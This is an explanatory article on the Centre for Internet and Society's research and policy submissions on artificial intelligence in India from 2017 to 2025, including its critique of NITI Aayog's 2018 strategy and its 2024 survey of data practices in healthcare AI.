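# The Centre for Internet and Society's research on artificial intelligence in India, 2017 to 2025

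## The organisation and the policies it responded to

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru, India, that studies internet and technology policy. It is unrelated to the Stanford centre of the same name. From 2017 to 2025 its researchers studied how Indian hospitals, banks, manufacturers and government departments were using artificial intelligence (AI), and they commented on several of the government's AI policy papers. These papers were strategies, statements of principle and draft guidelines, not laws, so any influence CIS had on them had to come through its written comments and the supporting research.

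### Origins, people and fields of work

Sunil Abraham, a free-software advocate who had earlier managed a United Nations open-source programme, co-founded CIS in 2008. The lawyer Lawrence Liang came up with the idea, and the entrepreneur Anurag Dikshit provided the first funding. CIS registered as a society, a common legal form for Indian non-profits, in August 2008, according to Sunil Abraham's *Centre for Internet and Society*, an online record of its annual reports. It opened a second office in Delhi in 2012–13, after the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit behind Wikipedia, gave it a two-year grant. The contact details on the CIS website now list only the Bengaluru address.

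The Centre for Internet and Society lists its fields as accessibility for people with disabilities, access to knowledge, intellectual property, openness (including open data and open-source software), internet governance, telecommunications, privacy and cyber-security. Much of this work was aimed at government from the start. According to the yearly summaries in its *Read Our Annual Reports and Audit Reports*, the Centre drafted a web accessibility policy for the government's National Informatics Centre in 2008–09. In 2011–12 it published a study, produced with Google, of how liability rules for online platforms discourage free expression. Two years later it drafted a privacy bill as part of a project with the campaign group Privacy International. These older interests carried over into its AI work, which often deals with privacy law, open data and copyright.

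Abraham was executive director until 2020, when Amber Sinha succeeded him. In October of that year Abraham joined Facebook to run its public policy team in India. Sinha had already worked on AI, writing the first health study with Yesha Paul, Elonnai Hickok and Udbhav Tiwari. Shweta Mohandas contributed to the research throughout the period. She helped to map the companies for that study and co-led a much larger health survey in 2024. In 2025 she wrote the comments on the government's draft guidelines with Anubha Sinha and Amrita Sengupta, who had been the survey's principal investigator.

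### From sector study to submission

CIS's AI work began with a set of studies, which it called a compendium, on healthcare, manufacturing, governance and finance. Each study covered what people in the sector were using AI for, who was building and regulating it, what effects it had or might have, and what policy problems it posed.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, Paul, Hickok and colleagues took AI to mean a dynamic learning system that can be used in making decisions and acting on them. They searched news items, company websites, academic articles and industry reports for AI products in each part of the health industry, using terms such as "neural networks" and "fuzzy logic", and added material from interviews and an expert roundtable. For the legal chapters, they compared Indian rules with those of the United States and Britain.

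This is a reasonable way to survey a new field, but it finds only what companies and newspapers choose to announce. It cannot show how many hospitals use a product or whether the product works. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their map may be incomplete. The study's division of medical AI into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems comes from a single interview, as does its forecast that tools which assist doctors will do better in India than tools which could replace them.

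CIS used the roundtables to test its findings with people in the industry. The first brought doctors, medical start-ups and think tanks together in Bengaluru on 30 November 2017, and opened with CIS presenting its research (Mohandas, 2017, *AI and Healthcare in India*). A second, on 19 January 2018, included multinational companies, academics and think tanks, according to CIS's *AI and Manufacturing and Services in India*.

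In 2018 the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published a policy brief with recommendations drawn from its sector studies. Its advice on clinical trials reflects the choice of informants. Start-ups had complained that doctors and hospitals asked them for proof of a clinical trial, and in the brief CIS calls such trials expensive, slow and "inappropriate forms of certification" for medical devices and digital health platforms. This is the sellers' view, and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic tool might well disagree. However, CIS also passes on the start-ups' proposal to run trials jointly with doctors, and adds that such partnerships must not compromise rigour.

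CIS's most direct method is making written submissions to government. It responded to both national AI papers of 2018, the draft principles of 2020 and the draft guidelines of 2025. Its staff also write for newspapers. Abraham, for instance, wrote in the *Business Standard* in January 2018 about data breaches and Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

Abroad, CIS works through the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and civil society groups. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI adds new organizations to its network* reports that CIS joined in May 2017 with 21 others, including Intel, Sony and Human Rights Watch. The Partnership on AI said new members would help the board "define and drive forward a shared vision". CIS was still a partner in February 2025, when Sengupta presented the health survey to other members at an online event described in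 the Partnership on AI's *PAI Partner Roundtable* (2025).

### Who paid for the AI work

Google India funded the sector studies, according to *Artificial Intelligence in India*, the web page on which the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) introduces the compendium. CIS describes the reports there as drafts and says it removed the interview quotations from the banking study in June 2018 while it waited for confirmation of them.

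The Centre for Internet and Society's list of donors by year includes Google India for 2018–19 and 2019–20 but not for 2017–18, when the research began. Late payment is a likely explanation. In an older list, covering 2008 to 2013, the Centre left out donors who had signed an agreement but had not yet paid, and it may have continued to do so.

CIS published the older list of donors, with amounts, because some news reports had attributed its criticism of government policy to its funding. It said that donors do not dictate its positions. Among the donors whose contributions can be totalled from that list, the Kusuma Trust gave the most, about 91 million rupees over five years.

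Google sells AI products in India and had an interest in how the country would regulate them. The 2018 brief, which builds on the studies Google funded, calls for a comprehensive privacy law covering public and private bodies and for more discussion of data as a source of market power, which a company in Google's position seems unlikely to have requested. It also urges the government to promote open-source AI tools, and gives Google's TensorFlow as its first example. These recommendations do not establish whether the funding affected the research, and a funder's influence might show more in the choice of questions than in the answers.

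The 2024 health survey had a different backer, the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which is a joint venture of an American university and a company that sells AI. In *AI for Healthcare*, Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues (2024) credit the lab with supporting the work "in whole or in part" and state that this support implies no endorsement.

Other donors gave to CIS as a whole, and some of that money may have funded AI research. The Hewlett Foundation's *Centre for Internet and Society* (2020) records one such grant, of $115,000 over two years. The Partnership on AI is on the donor list for 2018–19 and 2019–20. The list ends that year, so it doesn't show who paid for the 2025 comments.

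### The loss of foreign funding in 2025

Most of these donors are foreign, and an Indian non-profit may take foreign money only if it is registered under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010 (FCRA). Registration must be renewed every five years, according to a ThePrint report on another research institute. CIS lost its registration in early 2025.

The first programme affected was Access to Knowledge, CIS's Wikimedia programme, which trained and supported volunteer editors across India. On 7 April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had cancelled a separate grant to CIS for a conference in Kochi, citing "recent regulatory changes in India". Two days later CIS announced that the programme itself would halt and that its team was "actively exploring possible solutions". Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2025) covered both announcements in *India cut off from Wiki money*,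 an article for *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write. They reported that CIS had applied for renewal without success and that the reason was not public.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026) and seven other groups, the Ministry of Home Affairs cancelled 22,498 registrations over the past decade, and nearly 14,500 remain in force. The groups accuse the government of using the Act to silence dissent. The ministry says it can reasonably expect organisations to comply with the law. The totals and the general dispute cannot explain what happened in CIS's case.

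CIS may now find it harder to get back onto the register, because in June 2026 the ministry adopted rules that limit foreign-funded work to a list of permitted activities. Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories read the list as excluding policy research, which is most of what CIS does. CIS can still accept Indian donations and asks for them on its website.

The registration mattered for AI research as well as for Wikipedia, because CIS would need one to receive a new grant from a donor like the Notre Dame-IBM lab. It is hard to establish what CIS has done on AI since then. Its comments on the draft guidelines date from 6 March 2025, a month before the Wikimedia announcement. At the end of April it posted an account of a round table on Big Tech and innovation that touched on AI. In December 2025 its list of posts had one later item, a brief of 31 May on social protection for platform workers.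 The list is poor evidence that research stopped, because staff may have published elsewhere or the list may not have been updated.

### India's AI policy papers, 2018 to 2025

NITI Aayog and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued most of the documents that CIS responded to. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, can propose a strategy but cannot make rules. MeitY leads on AI governance and can make rules under the general laws on information technology and data protection. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry also set up its own task force early on.

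| Date | Document | Issued by | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Report of the AI Task Force | Task force of the Ministry of Commerce and Industry | No, advice to government |
| June 2018 | *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (the National Strategy) | NITI Aayog | No, a discussion paper |
| July 2020 | *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (the Responsible AI draft) | NITI Aayog | No, a working document |
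| February and August 2021 | Final papers on responsible AI, in two parts | NITI Aayog | No, principles and advice |
| March 2024 | IndiaAI Mission | Union government, through MeitY | It commits public money but puts no duties on developers |
| January 2025 | *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (the 2025 subcommittee report) | Subcommittee set up by MeitY | No, a draft for comment |
| November 2025 | *India AI Governance Guidelines* | MeitY | No, voluntary guidelines |

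The task force mainly looked for places to use AI. Reddy (2018) reviewed its report and counted ten domains in which the task force wanted rapid adoption, from manufacturing and health to national security. NITI Aayog's far longer paper followed within three months. MeitY, a third arm of the government planning for AI at the time, had set up four committees in February 2018, including one on legal, regulatory and cyber-security questions.

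Unlike the other policies, the IndiaAI Mission is a spending programme. Vipra (2025), in *Towards AI sovereignty*, puts the mission's subsidy for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, at around 50 billion rupees ($584 million).

Vipra also describes how often the government changed its position on regulation. In April 2023 MeitY told parliament that it had no plans to regulate AI. In July the telecommunications regulator recommended a regulatory framework as a matter of urgency. In March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory telling "significant" technology firms to get government permission before they released AI models. The advisory was not meant to be legally binding, and the ministry dropped the requirement fifteen days later, after criticism. These events support Vipra's judgement that Indian AI policy has lacked "strategic coherence". This was awkward for an organisation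 that works by commenting on drafts, because MeitY had no obligation in 2025 to follow a point that NITI Aayog had accepted in 2020.

AI developers were subject to some laws in these years. The 2018 brief names rules on medical devices, credit information and investment advice that already applied to some AI products. In 2023 parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. CIS sent MeitY comments on the draft rules under that Act and on the AI guidelines in the same week of March 2025.

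In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) writes that the government now thinks India may need a law on AI itself, and argues that such a law should hold the state to the same standard as business. CIS made a related argument in its 2018 brief, which held that the government should carry the main responsibility when a public service uses AI, even if a private company built the system.

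## The response to the 2018 National Strategy

NITI Aayog published the National Strategy on 4 June 2018, according to *Welcome AI!*, a summary by the digital rights group SFLC.in. CIS posted its response nine days later. CIS agreed that India should use AI for economic and social ends, but objected that NITI Aayog wanted to spread the technology before the country had laws to control it. CIS revisited these objections in a policy brief later that year, as did one of its researchers in 2019, and they changed their minds on some points.

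### What NITI Aayog proposed

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* picks out five sectors for government effort: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. NITI Aayog chose sectors where it thought private companies alone would not deliver what society needed. Farming, for example, employs 49% of India's workforce, but the consultancy McKinsey had ranked it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, so companies had little reason to invest.

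NITI Aayog proposed two tiers of research institution. Centres of Research Excellence, based at leading institutes, would do basic research and get 500 million to 1 billion rupees each. International Centres for Transformational AI, led by industry, would turn that research into products. Each would get 2 to 5 billion rupees from government and companies for its first five years.

NITI Aayog also wanted to make more data available. The government would publish machine-readable datasets from its social programmes and help to pay for labelled data, for instance in Indian languages. A National AI Marketplace would have separate sections for data, data labelling and finished AI models. With its patients' consent, a diagnostic centre could sell their scans to an AI company, which would then not have to collect its own. The government would set standards for consent, anonymisation and security,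 and private firms would run the exchanges.

The last part of the plan was the AI garage. NITI Aayog called India a "perfect 'playground'" for companies and institutions worldwide to develop products for emerging economies. For example, a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis early could be refined in India and then used in South East Asia or Africa.

### What CIS welcomed and what it found missing

Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, called the strategy well researched and "a welcome step". They liked the plan for private marketplaces under public rules, though they wanted the legal framework spelled out. They also credited NITI Aayog with treating transparency, fairness, privacy and safety in more detail than the March report of the commerce ministry's AI Task Force. They objected that the government had released both documents inconspicuously and without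 asking for public comments. CIS responded to the Task Force separately, in a piece subtitled "The first steps towards India's AI framework".

The Task Force did better than NITI Aayog on disability, having made technology for disabled people one of its ten domains, which NITI Aayog left out. Abraham and colleagues found the omission surprising in a strategy meant to find the applications with the greatest social impact. This is their best point about the choice of sectors, because they judge NITI Aayog by its own criterion. Private companies are also unlikely to fill the gap without help.

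Their case for adding manufacturing and services is weaker. They argued that manufacturing matters for growth, safety and jobs, and that AI in services raises questions about consumers' privacy. But they did not answer NITI Aayog's reason for leaving these sectors out. Banks were already adopting AI, and a survey by the consultancy BCG had ranked India third in the world for AI in manufacturing, with 19% of companies using it to a significant extent, so these industries hardly needed government help to adopt it. They may need regulation, and NITI Aayog listed manufacturing and financial services among the sectors that should get guidelines on privacy, security and ethics.

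CIS was also worried that the strategy omitted defence, because India was chairing the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that year. In the magazine *Fountain Ink*, CIS researcher Arindrajit Basu (2019) later described Indian military interest in AI for surveillance, cyber defence and robot soldiers. He thought lethal autonomous weapons were still a long way off.

### Surveillance in smart cities

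CIS's most specific objection was to a plan for policing cities. NITI Aayog suggested command centres with "sophisticated surveillance systems" to keep checks on people's movement, and software that would read social media to predict activities that could "disrupt public peace". It reported that crime in Surat, a city in Gujarat with more than 600 networked cameras, had fallen by 27% after the city adopted AI-powered safety systems. It gave no source for this figure and did not compare Surat with other cities. In the same chapter, it warned about hackers but not about privacy.

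Abraham and colleagues replied that this conflicted with due process and with the principle that the police need reasonable suspicion before acting against someone. They added that a court might be unable to examine how such a system reached its results. They argued that surveillance had to be lawful and consistent with international human rights norms, which they listed in a footnote as legality, legitimate aim, necessity, adequacy and proportionality.

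Basu drew a shorter test from Indian law, using the Puttaswamy case, in which nine Supreme Court judges recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under this test, a government that wants to infringe the right needs a law that permits the infringement, a clearly defined objective, and a means that restricts rights as little as possible.

Neither paper applies its test to the Surat model. NITI Aayog named no law under which a city could track its residents or collect their posts, so the proposal would fail either test unless such a law exists or a legislature passes one. Even with such a law, a city would have to define its objective. Preventing a stampede at a festival would probably qualify, but predicting anything that might disturb the peace is much vaguer and could include a lawful protest.

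The city would then have to show that no milder method would work. For crowd safety, NITI Aayog described a system that Accenture, a consultancy, had built for Singapore's fiftieth anniversary. It estimated the size of crowds and predicted their behaviour, which a city can do without identifying anyone. The test would therefore allow some of the smart-city plan but rule out general monitoring of people's movements and opinions.

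*AI in India: A Policy Agenda*, a 2018 brief from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), recommended that government departments assess the likely effects of an AI system, including its effects on due process and human rights, before deploying it. Courts usually review a system after it is in use. Under the procedure, which CIS took from the AI Now Institute in New York, the department would assess its own system, outside researchers would review it, and the public would receive notice and a chance to comment. The department would also have to pay special attention to vulnerable groups who may not be able to speak up. CIS wanted more caution about police use of AI than about uses such as weather alerts for farmers.

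### Patents and co-regulation

NITI Aayog listed India's "unattractive" intellectual property regime among the obstacles to AI and asked for a task force to change it. Abraham and colleagues pointed out that NITI Aayog never said whether to change Section 3(k) of the Patents Act, which excludes algorithms from patents. They saw no historical evidence that developers need patents to create AI, and warned that widespread patenting could keep small companies from building or using it. They preferred a compensatory liability regime, in which others may use an innovation without permission but must pay its creator.

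The warning about small companies is sensible, given how much NITI Aayog relied on start-ups. The alternative is much less developed. CIS's supporting footnote concerns the sharing of microbes among researchers, and CIS did not explain who would set the payments for an algorithm. It also asked for a legal standard to separate AI algorithms from other algorithms, but did not say how to distinguish them or why the law would need to if neither kind could be patented.

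CIS objected to relying too much on companies to regulate themselves. Abraham and colleagues wrote that India lacked strong industry bodies and that self-regulation is hard to enforce. They proposed co-regulation, an idea from an earlier government-appointed expert group on privacy. Industry would write binding standards in line with a national privacy law, and a Privacy Commissioner would approve and enforce them. They also wanted the government to check whether it could amend existing sector rules before writing new ones, since amending is often quicker.

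This criticism overstates how far NITI Aayog relied on self-regulation for privacy. Its list of measures starts with a data protection law and sector frameworks, and self-regulation comes fifth. The criticism fits its liability proposals better. NITI Aayog wanted developers to assess possible damage themselves, and to have limited liability if they had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor the product. It also wanted courts to reject lawsuits based only on a fear of future harm. CIS said such safe harbours should wait for proper testing standards, but it did not discuss the bar on lawsuits, which could have blocked a challenge to a dangerous system before it hurt anyone.

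Co-regulation had its own difficulties in 2018. India had no general privacy law and no Privacy Commissioner, although a committee was drafting a data protection bill. Co-regulation also needs competent industry bodies to write the standards, and CIS had just said that India lacked them. A regulator with real powers could reject weak drafts, but it would need staff who understood the technology, and CIS mentioned India's "limited regulatory budget".

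### Audits, source code and kill switches

CIS wanted much more transparency than NITI Aayog did. NITI Aayog argued that developers should explain how their systems reach decisions but should not have to publish code, because few customers could read it. It also worried that people might game a system if they knew its parameters. Abraham and colleagues answered that explanations cannot solve every problem of transparency. They wanted the public to be able to audit AI used by government, especially where it affects fundamental rights, and wanted source code to be available in some circumstances.

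NITI Aayog and CIS had different readers of the code in mind. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool may have no use for the code, but an expert witness in a criminal trial might need it. Even the expert would learn little from the code alone if the system was trained on data. NITI Aayog noted in its plans for the marketplace that the predictive power of such a model lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A useful audit would need access to the trained model and probably to its data, and CIS did not explicitly ask for this access. Basu later agreed with NITI Aayog that opening up the code may not help many of the people a system affects.

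CIS also claimed that people could already reverse engineer private companies' AI under "Section 107" of the Indian Copyright Act. The Copyright Act, 1957, ends at section 79, and section 107 is the fair use provision of the United States Copyright Act. The underlying claim is partly right, because section 52 of the Indian Act lets someone who lawfully possesses a program study and test how it works, and obtain the information needed to make other programs work with it. But this right would not help someone whose bank used software on its own servers to reject their loan application, because that person never possesses the program.

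On fairness, NITI Aayog suggested looking for bias in each use of AI, assessing its effects and finding ways to reduce it. Abraham and colleagues found this too vague and listed four regulatory tools: self-certification, certification by a self-regulatory body, discrimination impact assessments, and investigations by the privacy regulator. The first two are forms of self-regulation, which they criticised elsewhere in the paper.

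CIS's point that fairness has several definitions, and that a developer may have to choose between them, was better supported. Suppose a lender wants to treat two communities fairly. It could approve the same share of applicants from each, or require the same predicted chance of repayment from everyone. If the predicted chances differ between the communities, it generally cannot do both. CIS called for research by computer scientists, statisticians, ethicists and lawyers on such choices, but did not say which definition the law should prefer.

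Basu's partial answer was that any Indian law on AI discrimination should cover disparate impact, meaning unintended harm to a group. For example, an insurer that sets premiums by postal code may end up charging a minority more because of where its members live. The Supreme Court had mostly looked at the grounds on which someone discriminates, and Basu thought it had therefore not properly recognised unintended discrimination.

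For dangerous systems, Abraham and colleagues wanted three safeguards:

- a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision, wherever there are significant risks to safety or human rights;
- a human rights impact assessment for all autonomous AI;
- a mandatory kill switch for all "kinetic" AI, meaning AI that moves physical things.

The kill switch is the least thought through of these. The paper supports it only with a 2016 *Forbes* article about research at Google DeepMind, and stopping a machine is not always safe. A car that loses power on a motorway may cause the accident the switch was meant to prevent. The Centre for Internet and Society had become less certain by the time of the policy brief, which listed kill switches and humans in the loop among the questions the government still had to answer about its own use of AI.

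A more general weakness of the June paper is that CIS rarely named a body to carry out its demands and never estimated their cost. NITI Aayog also deliberately left out most costs, because it wanted wider consultation first. In the brief, CIS proposed that a central agency set the direction and that sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India, write rules for particular uses. It also suggested a permanent committee to review algorithms, but did not say who would sit on it, what powers it would have or when it would step in.

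### The dispute over the AI garage

CIS used its sharpest language about the strategy's "garage" proposal. India had no comprehensive privacy law and had not settled how its existing rules applied to AI, so Abraham and colleagues feared that companies would try out unproven products on people with little protection. They wrote that India should not seek leadership among developing countries by "using Indians as test subjects for technologies whose effects are unknown". CIS repeated the warning in its 2018 policy brief. Basu later used the phrase "guinea pigs", but he also saw a better version of the idea, in which India would work with other emerging economies on rules that protect the most vulnerable.

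However, there is a good reason to test AI in India. *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy* (Aneja, 2019) gave the example of IBM's Watson, which the Manipal hospital group had adopted to help diagnose and treat cancer. Doctors saw a strong risk of misdiagnosis because IBM had trained the system on data from American patients. Without Indian trials, Indian patients would get products nobody had tested on people like them. CIS accepted this in its policy brief, which called for health AI trained on Indian data.

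The question is therefore how people should be protected during a test. The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) suggested in the brief that projects should have "clear benefits for India". This is a weak standard, since a farming app could meet it by earning money for Indian exporters while giving bad advice to the farmers who tried it first. A rule to protect those farmers would require their consent and compensate them for losses, but CIS did not propose one. Aneja doubted that consent could protect people in a country where many have had little schooling.

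### The case for speed, and a different complaint

NITI Aayog's case for rapid adoption is based partly on need. India had fewer than 500 expert cancer pathologists for more than a million new cases a year, and software that helped general pathologists could fill some of the gap. In farming, Microsoft and the crop research institute ICRISAT had texted more than 3,000 farmers advice on when to sow, and NITI Aayog reported that yields rose by 10% to 30%. On this view, delaying adoption also harms people. NITI Aayog also pointed out that officials and judges are already biased and that algorithms might do better, though it thought AI should meet much higher standards of privacy and protection.

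NITI Aayog also argued that countries which waited a few years to adopt AI were unlikely to catch up. Only 22% of Indian firms used AI in any business process, and Indian AI start-ups had raised $87 million in 2017, against more than $28 billion in China. But elsewhere in the strategy, NITI Aayog wanted India to exploit the advantages of being a late mover, which suggests that India could have delayed briefly to pass a privacy law and still caught up. NITI Aayog's estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035 came from Accenture, which sells AI services. NITI Aayog also thanked Accenture for a "special contribution" to producing the strategy. CIS did not raise this connection.

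The argument from need is the stronger of the two, and CIS never fully answered it. CIS did not say which uses were safe enough to go ahead while parliament worked on a privacy law. Texting farmers about sowing dates requires far fewer safeguards than running a camera network, and the brief's distinction between farmers and police would have been a good basis for a list of safe uses.

In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Suri (2025) argued that India could not lead in AI without more talent, data and research, and that it needed a plan for competitiveness alongside "AI for All". India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on research and development, while countries that focus on innovation typically spend 3% to 4%. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, and only about a fifth stayed in 2022.

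According to Suri's figures, the government allotted 9.9 billion rupees over five years to its first three AI centres of excellence, or about 3.3 billion each. This is within the range NITI Aayog had suggested for the industry-led centres in its plan, but Suri considers it too little to attract the best researchers and pay for computing power and data.

Suri treats India's low share of AI patents as a sign of weak research, whereas CIS saw patents as a possible barrier to small companies. They are closer on data, since both object to a few large firms controlling most of it. Suri wants Indian start-ups to be able to use data from telecoms companies, online shops, digital payments and hospitals, subject to consent and privacy rules. Basu had warned that buyers in a data marketplace might be able to identify people from anonymised records. That risk grows as buyers combine more datasets, but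 combining them also makes the data more valuable. NITI Aayog observed that health and education records on the same million people are worth more together than apart.

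## Research on data, privacy and AI in healthcare

CIS's early sector studies drew on company websites and news items, which contain little information about where developers got the data in an AI product, whether anyone checked it, and what rights the people it describes have. CIS addressed those rights in a 2018 analysis of India's draft data protection law. In 2024, it examined where the data came from and whether it was checked, in a survey of 500 people who worked with AI in healthcare.

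### Automated decisions and the data protection law

In 2018 a government-appointed committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna published a draft privacy law. The Centre for Internet and Society compared it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, people can refuse to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Companies must also tell people about such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

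The committee deliberately left these rights out. It preferred to make companies responsible for removing discrimination from their automated decisions, and said that anyone who still suffered discrimination could go to court. This approach has some merit, because repairing a system corrects all its decisions, while one person's complaint may correct only one.

CIS replied that the bill did not let people decide how companies process their data and did not address "black box" algorithms, whose workings people cannot see. The second omission undermines the committee's own remedy, because a patient can hardly sue her insurer for discrimination if she does not know that software rejected her claim.

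CIS liked other parts of the bill, including its definition of harm, which covered discrimination and the refusal of a service after an evaluative decision. Many companies using AI would have to assess the risks beforehand and undergo data audits, which CIS thought would enable the regulator to hold them to account. CIS had also told the committee that automated decisions in public services should be "just, fair and reasonable", the standard that Indian courts apply to laws restricting personal liberty. The committee required "fair and reasonable" processing from both companies and the state. CIS thought the committee had partly adopted its suggestion, but was unsure whether the constitutional standard would apply.

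Parliament never passed this bill. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or to have one explained. But organisations must make sure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it to make a decision that affects the person. The government can designate some organisations as "significant data fiduciaries", which must assess the risks of their processing and appoint an independent auditor. Rules issued in November 2025, which gave these organisations eighteen months to prepare, also require them to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

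The Act treats health data like any other personal data, although earlier drafts gave it extra protection as "sensitive" data. Sengupta and colleagues criticised this in 2024, before the rules came out. They suggested that the rules cover anonymisation and automated decisions, and classify companies that process health data as significant data fiduciaries. The final rules include the software check but not this classification, so a hospital chain or AI developer has to do the check only if the government designates it a significant data fiduciary.

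### How CIS surveyed the health sector

According to the project page for the 2024 study, the Centre for Internet and Society planned to look for an AI auditing framework suited to organisations in the "majority world", meaning developing countries. An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, its data or its effects, by the system's developer, its user or an outside party. The finished study is less ambitious, describing how data moves through health AI in India and what audits exist, and recommending improvements.

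Between January and April 2024, 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies filled in web surveys. CIS also interviewed 18 people, including doctors, developers, academics and officials. A data collection agency found the survey respondents through its own database and commercial ones such as LinkedIn Sales Navigator. The agency accepted only people who already understood healthcare AI and worked with it.

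This is a sensible way to find people who know how these systems work, but it cannot show how common AI is in Indian hospitals. CIS acknowledges that the sample does not represent the wider population. About two-thirds of the institutional respondents worked at private hospitals or private research institutes, and only 1% worked at community health centres or clinics. CIS tried unsuccessfully to include patient advocacy groups.

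The answers are self-reported, and CIS warns that some people may have given the answer that sounded best. Nobody from an institution or a technology company said that their organisation failed to verify its data, which suggests that some did. The research team removed or rechecked inconsistent responses, but this would not catch someone who exaggerated consistently. CIS mainly used descriptive statistics, so a gap of a few points between groups means little.

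CIS also defined AI broadly, as any system that uses techniques such as machine learning or language models to assist, automate or replicate tasks associated with human intelligence. Some respondents may therefore have been thinking of cancer-screening tools and others of chatbots.

### Where the training data comes from

CIS studied the "data supply chain" in four stages: sourcing, processing, model development and deployment. At the sourcing stage, about half of each group used a roughly equal mix of open data, which anyone can use, and proprietary data, such as a hospital's own records. Large technology companies could negotiate access to the records of big hospitals, while start-ups had less bargaining power and combined whatever data they could find.

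About 44% of respondents from healthcare institutions, and the same share of medical professionals, used open data from other countries, such as the United States or European nations. Among technology respondents, 48% chose a category that includes TensorFlow and Google Images. CIS also treats this as a sign of dependence on rich countries, but it is weaker evidence because the category includes Google Scholar and SSRN, which are sources of research papers. These figures do not measure how much of a system's training data came from abroad. An executive at one diagnostic start-up said that most of its data was Indian.

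A doctor who studies AI in critical care gave an example of how external data can lead to a wrong diagnosis. An oxygen saturation of 90% may be normal for a patient with lung disease but would be low for most healthy people, so a model that learned its thresholds from other kinds of patients would misjudge this one. The doctor blamed reliance on external datasets, but the patient in this example differs by illness rather than nationality, and an Indian dataset with too few lung patients would cause the same error. Another interviewee, an academic, said that software trained on Europeans and Americans learns to look for abnormalities in ways that may not work for Indians. CIS did not test any system on Indian patients, so its study cannot show how often this happens.

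Collecting more Indian data would help only if the data represented more of India's population. Interviewees said that many doctors still write notes by hand, and CIS found that existing datasets record caste and gender poorly. Officials told CIS that the government had not yet carried out its policy of sharing anonymised health records with researchers and businesses.

### Cleaning and protecting the data

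Raw medical records need a lot of work before a developer can use them. An executive at a cancer-screening start-up described breast images labelled with the wrong side, so that a tumour appeared to be in the healthy breast. Several academics said private hospitals had better data than the public health system, whose data one of them called "deeply flawed". Developers who want the cleanest records therefore have to use those of patients who can pay for private care.

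Developers also have to watch for imbalance, when a dataset has far more examples of one kind than another. If 95 of 100 scans show healthy lungs, a model can be right 95% of the time by calling every scan healthy, but it will miss every sick patient. In the survey, 70% of respondents from technology companies said they looked for imbalance, compared with 36% from healthcare institutions. Institutions may check less often because most buy finished systems and may never see the training data.

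However, 58% of the institutional respondents said that they re-weighted or resampled data to prevent bias, which is a standard way to correct an imbalance. At least a fifth of them therefore claimed to do this without checking for bias. CIS does not comment on this mismatch. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions or overstated what they do.

Privacy measures were more common. Among respondents, 86% from institutions and 78% from technology companies anonymised data, but only 46% of medical professionals said their workplace restricted patient data to authorised staff. The 2023 Act applies only to data about identifiable people, so its duty to keep data accurate no longer covers a scan once a developer has properly anonymised it, even if the scan's label is wrong.

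### Developers, doctors and hospitals

Only 26% of technology respondents discussed AI with doctors, who would use their products, while 78% discussed it with other technology companies. A quarter of the respondents who developed or tested AI had more than five years' experience with AI in healthcare.

Of the 150 medical professionals surveyed, 55% gave regular feedback on the AI they used, but only 40% of those, about 33 people, gave it directly to the developer. Taking part in research was a more common way to give feedback. Direct contact can be very useful. Doctors told one cancer start-up about false alarms and missed cases, and the company used these reports to retrain its software.

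Nearly half of the medical professionals and institutional respondents considered transparency and explainability important ethical matters, but only 29% of technology respondents did. This difference may be one reason doctors hesitate to use AI, along with the extra work and the fear that it will replace them. Doctors and developers were both unsure who would be liable if a system made a wrong diagnosis.

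Most hospitals depend on outside suppliers. Among respondents from institutions, who could name more than one source of AI systems, 74% named start-ups and technology companies, and 11% had systems built in-house. In the launch summary, Sengupta and colleagues say that many of the models are copies of systems from the Global North. The study offers little evidence for this, since interviewees only supposed that many models came from abroad, and the survey figures cover who sold the systems, not where the models originated.

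Nearly half of the medical professionals found it hard to fit AI into their work, and 57% named a lack of training as an important problem. One technology executive said hospitals did not know which manager should buy AI or how to recover the cost from patients. A doctor discussing public hospitals said his workplace was still digitising its records and used no AI.

### What respondents called an audit

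CIS looked for audits at each stage and found little agreement about what "audit" means. Some interviewees used the word for internal checks on data quality, and others for compliance with regulations or international standards. One preferred the word "validate" and wanted to know who had approved a model before it reached patients. An academic in medical ethics proposed comparing a model's diagnoses with a doctor's. An executive at a large technology company complained that visiting auditors did not understand the technology.

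The survey does not show how many organisations carry out audits, because CIS asked about "reviews, evaluations, and audits" together, as people use the words interchangeably. When asked what they prioritised in such checks, 64% of technology respondents chose privacy and security, as did 70% and 77% of the two medical groups. These figures do not show how many had audited privacy and security. Only 7% of technology respondents reported regular security audits and vulnerability assessments.

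CIS concludes that current checks focus mainly on privacy and security. That is true of the medical groups, but slightly more technology respondents prioritised processing and cleaning data (66%) than privacy and security. Far fewer respondents, no more than 30% in any group, prioritised compliance with ethical guidelines on data use.

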